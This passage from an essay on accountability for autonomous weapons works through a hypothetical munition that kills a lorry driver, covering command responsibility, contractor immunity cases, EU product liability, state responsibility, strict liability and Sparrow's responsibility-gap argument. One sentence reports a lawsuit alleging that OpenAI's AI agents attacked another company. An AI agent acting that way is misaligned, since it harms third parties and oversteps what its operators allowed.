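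The majority held that commanders are not to blame for failing to do what they had no power to do. Commanders need not take every conceivable measure, and may choose the one that least disrupts the operation if they can reasonably expect it to work. Judges must identify what a diligent commander would actually have done, rather than list possibilities in hindsight.

A prosecutor could meet this last requirement more easily with an autonomous weapon than with a militia, because engineers can estimate how many lives an officer would have saved by cutting the mission from six hours to one or moving the search area off the road. But without a radio link, the commander had no power over the munition after launch and, under the majority's reasoning, would be excused for failing to stop it.

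Critics thought the acquittal was too generous to distant commanders. Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* pointed out that the trial judges had considered his location several times. An expert in ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* thought the majority had set quite a low standard, since the Statute requires "all" necessary measures.

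One of the three judges who acquitted Bemba also rejected the idea that distance alone protects a commander. Eboe-Osuji (2018), in *Concurring Separate Opinion of Judge Eboe-Osuji*, justified command responsibility by the danger that commanders create when they train, arm and deploy soldiers. On this view, a commander who later loses the power to control that danger must still show that he took measures "ahead of time" against foreseeable crimes.

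If courts applied that reasoning to weapons, the commander in the valley could not use the missing radio link as an excuse, because the time to take precautions was before launch. This seems right and is compatible with the majority's rule, since the commander could still act before launch. But Eboe-Osuji was writing about soldiers' crimes, and he also required the commander's failure to be wilful, amounting to connivance or condonation, so his test would not cover a commander who was only careless.

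Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, describe a "temporal displacement" gap, in which the time between authorisation and attack lets a commander disclaim knowledge of what the system did. They doubt that knowing a weapon's documented capabilities is enough to show that the commander should have known about a later violation. They cite the 2004 appeal of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander, in which the Yugoslavia tribunal said that knowing about just any risk, "however low", is not enough.

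That remark comes from the part of the judgment about ordering crimes, so it only weakly supports a point about command responsibility. But the same judgment did reject negligence as a basis for command responsibility. Malik and colleagues are right that Article 28 sets a broader standard, and that a fast weapon may give no warning before it strikes.

Delay alone is a poor defence. A general who sends a brutal unit into a city in March can be liable for its crimes in June without knowing who the victims will be, because the general knows what kind of crime to expect and can still act. A commander who launches the munition may know what kind of mistake to expect, but a mistake is not a crime by a subordinate. That is the main reason command responsibility fails here, and it would still fail if the munition struck one minute after launch.

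### Failing to stop a weapon in flight

The munition in the valley had no working link. With one, an operator might have seen the crane on video, recognised a civilian lorry and done nothing. In *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023), Bo asks whether failing to stop the weapon can itself be a war crime. She had explained her interest in omissions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Opinio Juris, 2020), arguing that autonomous processes make it hard to prove what the user foresaw and caused.

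Bo relies on the doctrine of commission by omission, under which someone who fails to prevent a harm can be guilty of causing it if they had a legal duty to prevent it and were able to. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* (2023) illustrates this with a person who watches someone drown. A lifeguard is a better example, because in many legal systems an ordinary passer-by has no duty to rescue, or commits only a minor offence by walking on. The operator resembles the lifeguard, since IHL already requires those who can cancel or suspend an unlawful attack to do so.

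An operator who recognises the lorry and lets the dive continue knows that a civilian will die. That supplies the mental element missing at launch, but the operator has still not committed an act. The Rome Statute is a poor basis for prosecuting this omission. *Revisiting Omission Liability at the ICC* (Opinio Juris, 2021) attributes the lack of a general rule on omissions to the negotiators' failure to agree on one. The Statute therefore covers omissions only through command responsibility and a few specific crimes, such as starving civilians. As with the chief engineer's silence, a charge has better prospects in a national court applying Additional Protocol I. An ICC prosecutor might instead argue that a commander who continues an operation after learning what the munition is about to hit is still directing the attack, much as English judges held that the driver who stayed parked on a policeman's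 foot was still acting.

Under Bo's theory, fault arises when the weapon is used, and nobody can fulfil the duty in advance. Training and an abort button help, but the operator must still decide to press the button when the lorry appears. However, officials who buy munitions without a link to an operator ensure at design time that no operator can be guilty in this way.

Bo therefore argues for a new treaty obligation to ensure human control over autonomous weapons. Her proposal would remove the incentive to leave out the communications link, but a link alone is not enough, because the enemy may jam it and an operator watching twenty munitions may have only seconds to notice one crane. If the operator could not realistically have intervened, the link should not count as control, because counting it would mainly give prosecutors someone to blame.

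### Which superiors could be liable for the driver's death?

In the known-defect case, no superior is liable for the first death, because the officer who launched the munition committed no crime. If the army investigates the strike properly, the findings change the legal position of everyone who reads them. If it does not investigate, a court could still ask whether the officers' superiors should have known what was happening, but only if it first finds that a subordinate committed a crime.

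When everyone knew the error rate, the two main legal frameworks each require a lower level of fault for a different person. At the ICC, a superior's negligence may be enough, but the officer who launches the munition must have known that a civilian would die, and a 26% chance does not meet that standard. Under Additional Protocol I, recklessness by that officer may be enough, but the superior must have had information pointing to the crime. A brigade commander who never asked where the munitions were flying might therefore escape liability under both. A commander who received the routes and casualty reports every week could be liable in a national court that followed the Galić judgment. States could close the gap in their own law by making recklessness enough to convict the launching officer and "should have known" enough to convict superiors.

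If nobody foresaw the behaviour, command responsibility adds no liability, because nobody committed a crime or had any warning of one. Careful testing also protects everyone who acted before the launch, but it would not protect an operator with a working link who saw the lorry in time and let the munition dive.

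## Who must answer when no one has committed a crime?

The driver's family can seek compensation from the company that made the munition or from the state whose army launched it, even if prosecutors have nobody to charge. The company may have to pay if its product was more dangerous than it should have been, and the state may have to pay if it broke international law.

### When is a weapon defective?

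A manufacturer can owe compensation to anyone its defective product injures, including people who never bought or used it. American courts distinguish a flaw in a single unit, such as a cracked casing, from a design defect, which every unit shares. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 summary of product liability law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk of harm and the product is not reasonably safe without it. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger.

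The known-defect case fits this definition well because the company knew about the danger, and adding recordings or raising the threshold would have been a reasonable alternative. As with moral blame, the commander's decision to launch would not break the link between the company and the harm. In the case of the known error rate, the family would have to show that the company could have built a more accurate munition without making it too expensive or useless against radars. Where nobody foresaw the behaviour, the claim would probably fail, since the American rule covers only foreseeable risks.

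Foreseeability matters in the same way in California's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to a November 2026 Los Angeles Times report, the suit rests on the allegation that an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on another company was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

### Why American courts protect military suppliers

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) lists the immunity of military manufacturers among the obstacles to civil claims over autonomous weapons. The main American rule on this immunity comes from a lawsuit over the death of David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot who survived a crash off the Virginia coast in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the manufacturer, Sikorsky, had designed the escape hatch badly, since it opened outwards and the water held it shut. A jury awarded him $725,000.

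In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a supplier of military equipment is not liable under state law for a design defect if:

1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them; and
3. the supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

People cannot sue the American government over its discretionary decisions, such as how much safety to give up for better performance in combat. The judges reasoned that letting people sue the manufacturer over the same decisions would defeat the purpose of this immunity, because the manufacturer would pass the cost on to the government. The requirements about specifications ensure that an official considered the design feature. The judges added the duty to warn because a manufacturer would otherwise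 have a reason to hide risks that might lose it the contract.

That duty removes the company's protection in the known-defect case, because the chief engineer told nobody about the crane lorries. In the known-error-rate case, the company did warn the army, so it would probably have a defence if officials approved the match threshold. If the contract only asked for a munition that finds radars, and the engineers chose the threshold themselves, the company would be like the air-conditioner supplier in the judges' example. There, the government specifies how much cooling it wants but not how to build the unit, so the supplier can obey both the contract and state safety law.

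This defence is harder to use when the software was trained on examples. An official can approve a threshold or a set of recordings, but nobody writes down the features that the software learns to associate with a radar. The company could therefore struggle to prove that anyone in government had considered the feature that led to the driver's death.

Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp", and that the defence would cover even a blatant defect if the contractor had missed it. His objection matters for autonomous weapons because the duty to warn covers only dangers the supplier knows about, so a company that tests thoroughly has more to disclose than one that hardly tests. A court could reduce the advantage of testing little by treating a specification as too vague if it does not mention testing.

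### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, was fighting Iranian gunboats when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that both civilian and military aircraft used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's air-defence system, Aegis, can fire by itself in some modes, but here the crew decided to fire. Crootof writes that Aegis labelled the airliner as an F-14. Saxon, relying on the American military investigation, says that the system worked as intended but that its console did not show whether the approaching aircraft was climbing or descending. The resulting confusion helped convince the crew that it was a military aircraft. On Saxon's account, the people who had designed the display years earlier contributed to the deaths.

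Relatives of four passengers sued the United States and twelve defence contractors. In *Nejad v. United States* (1989), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California ruled that the Constitution leaves such decisions to the President and the armed forces, so courts cannot review them. The contractors also argued that the case would expose state secrets. The same argument could matter a great deal in a case about the munition, because the family would need its test reports.

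Other relatives also lost, though they got slightly further on appeal. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that judges could hear the case, partly because the families wanted only money and were not asking a court to direct military operations. But the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows people to sue the American government for negligence, excludes claims arising from combatant activities in wartime. The judges thought Congress did not want fear of lawsuits to make soldiers cautious in battle. They also saw little sense in compensating the few victims of negligence when war deliberately harms so many others, and doubted that Americans would want to punish service members for mistakes made in defending themselves.

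The judges then extended this protection to the makers of Aegis. They held that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to people "against whom force is directed as a result of authorized military action". This protection is much wider than the defence in *Boyle*, because the makers did not have to show that the Navy had approved the design or that they had warned it of any dangers. If a court applied *Koohi* to the known-defect case, the company could hide the test report and still owe the family nothing.

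The court's reasons apply better to a ship's crew than to an engineer. Making an engineer more cautious about crane lorries two years before a battle endangers no soldier. The judges also relied on the fact that the airliner had left a partly military airport, flown near the fighting and failed to tell the ship that it was civilian. The lorry driver had no comparable warning and nobody to answer. On the Vincennes, people read the display and decided to fire the missile, whereas in the valley the software's mistake was enough to kill.

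Money eventually came through a claim between governments. According to *Availability of the Judgment Fund for Settlements With Foreign Countries*, a US government legal opinion, the President had offered the families voluntary (*ex gratia*) payments for humanitarian reasons. Iran sued the United States in the International Court of Justice in 1989, and the court's *Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988* (1996) shows that the two governments ended the case by agreement on 22 February 1996.

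The United States agreed to pay Iran $61.8 million over Iran Air Flight 655, which a U.S. warship shot down in 1988. The payment was part of a $131.8 million settlement recorded by the Iran-U.S. Claims Tribunal (1996), which hears disputes between the two countries. Accounts of the disaster sometimes give the full sum as the compensation for the flight. The United States never admitted fault. The settlement shows that a state may pay without anyone proving a crime, but it took nearly eight years and depended on a government willing to pursue the claim. Families could not count on that if their own government were weak, hostile to them or allied with the army that launched the munition.

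### What changed in April 2026

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) reduced the protection that contractors can claim in wartime. In 2016 Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative working for a Fluor subcontractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, blew himself up there, killing five people and wounding seventeen. Winston Hencely, a soldier who had confronted him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. The Army's investigation mainly blamed Fluor, whose poor supervision had let Nayeb borrow tools he did not need for his job and build the bomb with them.

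A federal appeals court had rejected Hencely's claim because it arose from combatant activities under military command. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed it to do the thing the plaintiff complains about. The Army had neither ordered nor authorised Fluor's lax supervision, and had instructed it to watch workers like Nayeb. State law is pre-empted only if the conduct "can reasonably be considered the military's own".

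Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that the Constitution gives war powers to the federal government alone. He expected Fluor to blame the military for admitting Nayeb to the base, which would lead a jury to second-guess wartime decisions. The same could happen with the munition, since a company sued over the lorry would ask why headquarters had left a road in the search area.

The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) notes that the ruling also displaces the tests two other appeals courts had used, and that Congress could restore the wider protection by statute. The ruling does not settle what happens to *Koohi*, which Justice Thomas's opinion does not mention. A manufacturer can still argue that Hencely was an American soldier whom a contractor had failed to protect, while the driver died from force that an army directed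 at him. But although the army had authorised attacks on radar vehicles, it had not authorised the company to conceal a defect. In the known-defect case, the family seems to have the stronger argument. If the army knew and accepted the error rate, the company can much more plausibly say that the decision was the military's.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold.

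Under the development-risk defence, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. The 1985 directive, which still covers older products, contains a similar defence. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice held that the relevant knowledge is the most advanced available at the time, provided that it was accessible, so a company cannot rely on its competitors' ignorance.

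This defence may fail even for unforeseen behaviour, where it seems most natural to raise it. No reasonable tester would have tried low sun, a wet road and a loose tarpaulin together. But the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, and a tester who happened to drive such a lorry past the sensors in those conditions would have discovered it with the equipment of the time. The company might reply that nobody can try every combination of weather, road and cargo. A court would have to decide whether a defect that can be found only by luck counts as undiscoverable.

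An English decision under the older directive is even less favourable to the company. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the High Court ruled on claims by patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some blood was infected, but for a time could not tell which bags. The judge refused the defence because the risk itself was known. Engineers also know that recognition software sometimes fails in untried conditions, though they cannot say which ones. If a judge accepted that description of the risk, the defence would be unavailable for almost all such software. But the blood case involved a single known disease, so a court could reasonably require a more specific description.

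The directive has no exemption for weapons, unlike the EU's AI Act, which excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. But it would not apply to a munition that never enters the European market, which may be the case when the manufacturer sells it directly to an army outside the EU. Judges would also have to decide how much safety a passer-by can expect from a product designed to destroy vehicles. A sensible answer is that people in ordinary lorries may expect the munition to reject lorries about as reliably as its maker promised the army. The family would then have difficulty basing a claim on the known error rate, since the munition performed as promised.

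The directive also lets EU countries, under certain conditions, deny manufacturers the development-risk defence for particular kinds of product. A government could do this for autonomous weapons, although it might then pay more for its own munitions.

### When a state is responsible

Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. A party that violates IHL must pay compensation "if the case demands". The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state is responsible if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations, and it must then make full reparation for the injury.

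It is easy to attribute the conduct of the commander and the headquarters staff to the state, even if they disobeyed orders. The chief engineer works for a private company, so her silence counts as the state's conduct only in special circumstances, for instance if officials directed or controlled what she did. Crootof would attribute the weapon's own actions to the state that fields it. That seems right, but it does not show that the strike on the lorry broke any rule.

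The general rules do not require anyone to have acted intentionally or carelessly. But Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) explain in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the rule the state is accused of breaking may require this. They consider it unresolved whether an unintended harmful incident amounts to a breach. If Gaeta is right that a strike on a civilian violates IHL even after a reasonable mistake, the state owes compensation in all three cases. If Jain is right that the targeting rules permit reasonable mistakes, the family must identify something the state's people should have done differently.

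A tribunal can hold a state responsible without identifying one person who did it, and one has already done so for a bombing that may have resulted from wrong settings. On 5 June 1998, during the border war between Eritrea and Ethiopia, Eritrean aircraft attacked the Ethiopian city of Mekele. Cluster bombs fell near a school and killed more than fifty civilians. Eritrea said it had been aiming at the airport. The claims commission set up by the two countries did not find that Eritrea had deliberately targeted the neighbourhood, and thought it possible that inexperienced staff had put inaccurate data into the aircraft's computers. In 2004 it still held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions.

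A state can also be responsible when the relevant knowledge was divided among its officials. Suppose that government testers, instead of the company, had discovered the confusion over crane lorries, and that the commander knew about the building site. Neither the testers nor the commander knew enough to be guilty of a war crime, but they worked for the same state, which could have put the two facts together. Bo and colleagues call state responsibility collective because many agents, at different stages, carry out a state's obligations. They warn that investigators may still find it difficult to link one agent's breach to another's.

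In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the deaths of British sailors whose ships had struck mines in Albanian waters, because Albania must have known of the mines and gave no warning. The judges did not establish who had laid them. A state is in a similar position if its testers know that a munition will strike crane lorries and do not tell the commander.

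### Can poor testing or a missing review be the breach?

The law on state responsibility can apply at design time even when criminal law does not. Bo and colleagues distinguish the basic prohibitions on weapons and attacks from the duties that help states comply with them, such as training soldiers, providing legal advice and reviewing weapons. Those supporting duties also apply in peacetime, so a state can break them before there is a war or a victim.

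A skipped legal review is the clearest example. A state that has joined Additional Protocol I breaches it on the day it buys the munition without the review that Article 36 requires, even if no lorry ever enters the valley. Poor testing is harder to classify because the treaty sets no minimum number of trials. The family would have to argue that a review based on inadequate evidence did not count as a review, or that using a poorly tested munition near traffic breached the duty of precaution.

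Saxon argues more broadly that states owe due diligence, meaning the reasonable preventive measures a well-run government would take, when they design, procure and use autonomous weapons. One of his precedents is the 1872 arbitration that held Britain responsible for failing to stop the construction and arming of a warship for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. But he admits that due diligence is a weaker basis than an outright violation, because an open-ended standard gives states more room to test its limits. The British case also concerned a neutral country's duties, so a tribunal would have to stretch it to cover the choice of test vehicles for recognition software.

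Even a proven breach may not bring the family any money, because a state owes reparation only for injury that its breach caused. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that Serbia had failed in its duty to try to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but ordered no financial compensation because Bosnia had not shown with enough certainty that action by Serbia would have averted the killings. The same question arises if the army skipped its review and the munition then killed the driver of a crane lorry. In the known-defect case, a competent reviewer would have asked for the test report and seen the problem, if the company had handed the report over. In the unforeseen case, the reviewer would have read a long list of successful tests and approved the munition, so the missing review did not cause the driver's death.

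Individuals also have trouble enforcing these rules. In 2009 a German colonel ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers near Kunduz in Afghanistan, which killed many civilians. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected claims by relatives in 2016, holding that the country's law on compensation for official wrongdoing did not cover military operations abroad. Germany had paid families without accepting a legal duty to do so.

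### Should states pay without fault?

Crootof proposes in "War Torts" that states should be strictly liable for what their autonomous weapons do, so they would pay however careful they had been. She compares the use of these weapons with other lawful activities that remain dangerous even when people take every care. The state is best able to control how its army designs and uses the weapon, and it has enough money to compensate victims. It could reduce or avoid payment only by proving that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

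Her most interesting argument is about how often armies use a weapon. A state that pays only when its people are careless has no financial reason to launch fewer munitions once it has met the required standard of care. Suppose instead that it owes €500,000 for every driver killed. With the invented figures used earlier, a six-hour mission causes 0.3 wrongful strikes on average, for an expected cost of €150,000, while a one-hour mission causes 0.05, for an expected cost of €25,000. Headquarters would have to ask whether the extra five hours were worth €125,000, even if no rule required a shorter mission. It would also have a reason to improve the software or keep the munition away from roads.

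Crootof also thinks it will be nearly impossible to prove who was careless. That claim is too pessimistic for the known-defect case, where a dated report shows what the company knew. It is much more convincing when the cause is how millions of learned settings responded to an unusual combination of light and cargo.

Many states already pay voluntarily. Crootof cites figures showing that the United States paid about $32 million to civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007. She suspects that governments object more to admitting guilt than to paying, as the Iran Air settlement suggests. She also suspects that a separate category for wrongs without criminal blame would make them more willing to accept a legal duty to pay.

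Crootof's 2016 article defines a war tort as a serious violation of IHL, so a state could still avoid payment by showing that the strike was lawful. If a careful commander's reasonable mistake breaks no rule, her scheme does not cover the unforeseen case, although she designed it for hard cases. Her later article, also called "War Torts" (2022), covers lawful but unintended harm too. In it, she describes an accountability gap in the law of war itself, because nobody is liable for such harm, however many civilians suffer it.

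The wider version also answers the objection that limiting strict liability to autonomous weapons could lead to more deaths. Suppose soldiers firing ordinary missiles mistake two lorries in 1,000 for radars, while an autonomous munition mistakes one. If the state pays only for the munition's errors, its finance ministry may prefer the missiles, which kill twice as many drivers. The judges in *Koohi* raised a related objection, asking why the law should compensate a few victims of war and not the rest. A state could avoid both problems by paying for mistaken strikes on civilians whatever weapon it used, but the cost would make governments even less likely to agree.

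Human Rights Watch objects that compensation does not amount to accountability. Paying a family does not establish that someone wronged them, and a rich state might treat the payments as an ordinary cost of war. This is a good reason to keep criminal law and state responsibility alongside strict liability, but families should still be compensated when there is nobody to prosecute. Publishing the number of wrongful strikes and the sums paid would somewhat reduce the risk that payments become routine.

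Enforcement is the proposal's greatest weakness. When Crootof wrote in 2016, only 72 of the 193 members of the United Nations had accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and China, France, Russia and the United States had not. She suggests a specialised tribunal, with independent representatives who could bring claims for victims whose governments will not. States that expect to use many autonomous weapons have little reason to create such a tribunal. A single country could pass a law allowing these claims in its own courts, but other states would probably assert immunity.

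### What the driver's family could claim

In the known-defect case, the family's best claim is against the company. Its concealment defeats the ordinary American defence for military suppliers, though some courts might still protect it under *Koohi*. That concealment alone does not make the state responsible, but the state's own conduct would come into question if the legal reviewers had accepted a summary of the tests without asking which vehicles the software confused with radars.

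When everyone knew the error rate, the family should look mainly to the state, because the company disclosed the risk and the army decided where to accept it. If the munition searched over a busy road that the army could easily have avoided, a tribunal could find a breach of the duty of precaution without deciding whether the commander, the staff or both made the error. A breach would be much harder to find if the munition searched over an empty plateau and hit a single lorry that had strayed from its route. The family might then have to rely on a voluntary payment.

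Under present law, victims get the least in the unforeseen case. An American court would probably find that the risk was not foreseeable. A European claim has a better chance if the directive covers the sale and the judge takes a strict view of what testers could have discovered. The state would owe nothing unless the strike counts as a violation or the army could have kept the munition away from the road with little difficulty.

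Strict liability would make the greatest difference here. An army that uses the munition benefits by destroying radars without risking pilots, and it knows that even careful testing will miss some errors. It seems fairer for the state to pay for those errors than for the driver's children to bear the loss, even if every engineer and officer did their job well. The family would receive the same sum as in the known-defect case, but the payment would not show whether anyone had done wrong.

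## If nobody could have foreseen the strike, is anyone to blame?

It is hardest to say whether anyone deserves moral blame for the driver's death when the engineers had tested carefully, the commander relied on their results, and nobody foresaw the strike. Philosophers disagree about whether such a death can be nobody's fault, and whether that would be a reason to give up the weapon.

### Sparrow's argument

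Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an aircraft with sophisticated AI that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. It does so on purpose, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. Prosecutors would charge a human pilot who did this with a war crime, and Sparrow asked whom they should charge instead. His argument runs as follows:

1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes, especially the deaths of civilians.
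2. The programmers cannot, because they neither controlled nor predicted the machine's choice.
3. The commander cannot, for much the same reason.
4. The machine cannot, because nobody can punish it.
5. Armies should therefore not use such weapons.

Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than people often suppose. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, point out that it applies only to a machine sophisticated enough to choose its own ends yet unable to feel pleasure or pain. Sparrow accepted that if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that people cannot always predict what it will do, using it is like firing long-range artillery, and the commander remains responsible for the decision to fire.

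The munition in the valley seems to be autonomous only in that sense. It misclassified a lorry as a radar vehicle, and did not choose to kill a civilian. Sparrow was uneasy about the artillery comparison, because armies buy "smart" weapons hoping they will be more reliable than ordinary ones. But by Sparrow's own account, the commander is the first person to question about the lorry, and the dispute is about what the commander must answer for.

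### Does every death need someone to blame?

Sparrow based his first premise on respect. He argued that an army treats people "like vermin" if nobody accepts responsibility for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were. He objected to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, and thought this was part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines. He did not require that someone be responsible for every death, since accidents happen in any war.

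*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) answers with the example of a bridge. If the bridge collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and probably the official who inspected it too. If it collapses because someone drove a seven-ton lorry over it despite a five-ton limit, the driver is to blame. But if it falls in a flood that engineers expect once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge would have done more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability the "tolerance level".

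For a weapon, public authorities would set this level, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to stay within the limits on use. Anyone who failed in one of these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone did their part and the weapon still killed a civilian, nobody would be to blame. The death would still infringe the victim's right not to be attacked, and someone might owe compensation, as a drug company might if its malaria pills cause hallucinations in a few patients.

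One wrongful strike does not show whether the munition is safe enough, just as one patient's hallucinations do not show whether the pills are. Even after the careful tests, the army would need to know how often the munition had failed across all its missions before it could honestly call the driver's death an acceptable failure.

Simpson and Müller set two conditions on the permitted risk. Civilians on the other side must face less danger than they would from an army without such weapons, and the danger must be as low as the technology allows. They set the first condition because the weapon moves risk away from soldiers, and civilians never agreed to take on that risk.

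Simpson and Müller illustrate the problem with an example from the philosopher James Lenman. In it, 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying from some cause, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk and leaves 20 deaths. Another leaves 11 deaths, but ten of them are among a million people whose risk has risen fivefold. Those people have a fair complaint, even though the second policy saves more lives. Simpson and Müller argue that a good autonomous weapon gives nobody this complaint, because it makes civilians safer too, though not by as much as soldiers.

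Whether the munition makes the drivers in the valley safer depends on how often the army attacks. Suppose, as before, that soldiers with ordinary missiles mistake two lorries in 1,000 for radars and the munition mistakes one. When 300 civilian vehicles pass, the soldiers kill 0.6 drivers on average and the munition kills 0.3. But if the army sends the munition three times where it would have risked its soldiers once, the average rises to 0.9, so the drivers are worse off even though the munition makes half as many mistakes per vehicle. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 overview, lists the fear that such weapons make wars or killings more likely as one of the main arguments against them. Simpson and Müller treat the risk of more wars as a separate objection, but their first condition already covers extra attacks within a war, because it concerns the danger people face, not the accuracy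 of each shot.

Bo rejects the usual comparison between machines and soldiers because most armies combine the two. Her objection applies less to Simpson and Müller, who compare an army that has these weapons with one that does not.

Their account leaves Sparrow's point about the relatives partly standing. Even if nobody is guilty, an inquiry can tell the family who sent the munition to the valley, why, what the tests covered and how the light and the tarpaulin caused the software's error. If the army refuses to explain, it fails the family even if nobody was at fault in the strike. *The Accountability Horizon*, a 2026 paper on governing groups of people and AI agents, credits Santoni de Sio and Mecacci with identifying four types of gap. One concerns blame and another people's ability to explain what happened, so an army could close the gap in explanation without closing the gap in blame.

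In the later *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow conceded that the case for calling these weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes maintained, though he thought it strong enough to support a ban. Simpson and Müller expect the feeling of disrespect to fade as robots become familiar, as they think it did with artillery. But a family might get used to the idea of such weapons and still reasonably want an explanation.

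### The programmer, the commander and the machine

Sparrow gave two reasons for excusing programmers. First, if the makers have told the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, whoever uses it anyway takes over the responsibility. Second, he thought that blaming the programmers of a machine that learns and makes its own choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

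The comparison with children fits the munition badly, because the munition has no aims of its own. *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018) describes such weapons as carrying out targeting decisions that their programmers have made. On that view, the engineers decided what would count as a radar, and the munition applied their decision to the lorry. This connects them more directly to the death than Sparrow allowed, but it does not make them blameworthy, because they had good reason to think their decision excluded lorries with cranes.

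In 2019, Johannes Himmelreich challenged the premise about commanders, arguing that it wrongly assumes they have no control over whether the weapon inflicts harm. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome, roughly, if giving an order would reliably bring it about and withholding the order would reliably prevent it. The commander need not steer the weapon or intend the result. Someone who leaves it to chance which of two people will die is responsible for the death, even if he hoped the other would die.

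Himmelreich shows that letting a machine pick the victim does not excuse a commander. His definition is less helpful in the lorry case. Had the tarpaulin been tied down, the same launch might have harmed no civilian, so the order did not reliably lead to the driver's death. The commander did, however, control whether people in the valley were exposed to the munition. Himmelreich also deliberately set aside the question of what a commander must know, and when nobody could have foreseen the strike, the commander's main defence is not having known.

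Sparrow argued that a machine cannot be punished unless it can suffer. If engineers ever built a machine whose suffering mattered as a person's does, sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* takes seriously the idea that robots could be responsible and punishable, and *The Accountability Horizon* cites evidence that ordinary people divide responsibility between humans and AI systems. But the munition has no interests that punishment could affect, and it destroyed itself in the strike. Champagne and Tonkens observe that fining a company, which does not suffer either, is useful only because its owners lose money.

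Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, argues that Sparrow has to decide whether the machine is a genuine agent. If it is, it bears responsibility for its choices, and switching it off might even wrong it. If it is not, responsibility falls on the people who contributed to the harm, to the extent that they knew or should have known about it and could have acted differently. Any remaining harm is a genuine accident, like the unforeseeable failure of any other equipment. His longer article, *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), calls it incoherent to suppose that a machine makes real decisions without being responsible for them.

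That last claim is too strong, because children make real decisions without being fully responsible. This is why Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody may be fully responsible when ten-year-olds commit a murder that their parents could not have foreseen. But the munition is much simpler than a child, so Robillard's account of non-agents applies to it. By that account, the driver's death was an accident.

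Sparrow could answer that accidents are no longer exceptional if an army has many weapons that fail in ways nobody predicted, because failures would be expected to occur regularly even if each one was a surprise. A commenter on Robillard's post raised a more practical difficulty. So many people shape the result that it may be impossible to work out what each of them should have known.

Robillard worries that talk of a responsibility gap lets designers and officers stop examining what they did. Calling a strike an accident can have the same effect unless armies investigate it. After an investigation, nobody who has read the findings can call a second strike of the same kind an accident.

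### Was it wrong to use the weapon at all?

Some writers place the fault in the decision to use a weapon that its owners cannot fully predict. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that any accountability gap created by AI results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" and is not inherent in the technology. Simpson and Müller make a similar point about child soldiers. They disagree with Sparrow, who thought it hard to hold the adults responsible because they do not fully control what armed children do. Simpson and Müller hold that Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in northern Uganda, is responsible for the killings, as are his adult lieutenants.

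They add that giving a learner the car keys and staying at home is negligent, even if the learner is almost competent. A driving test changes this by showing that someone is ready to drive alone. An army that uses an untested munition is like the owner who hands the learner the keys. In the unforeseen case, the munition had passed a thorough test, so it is more like a qualified driver who crashes on a hidden patch of ice.

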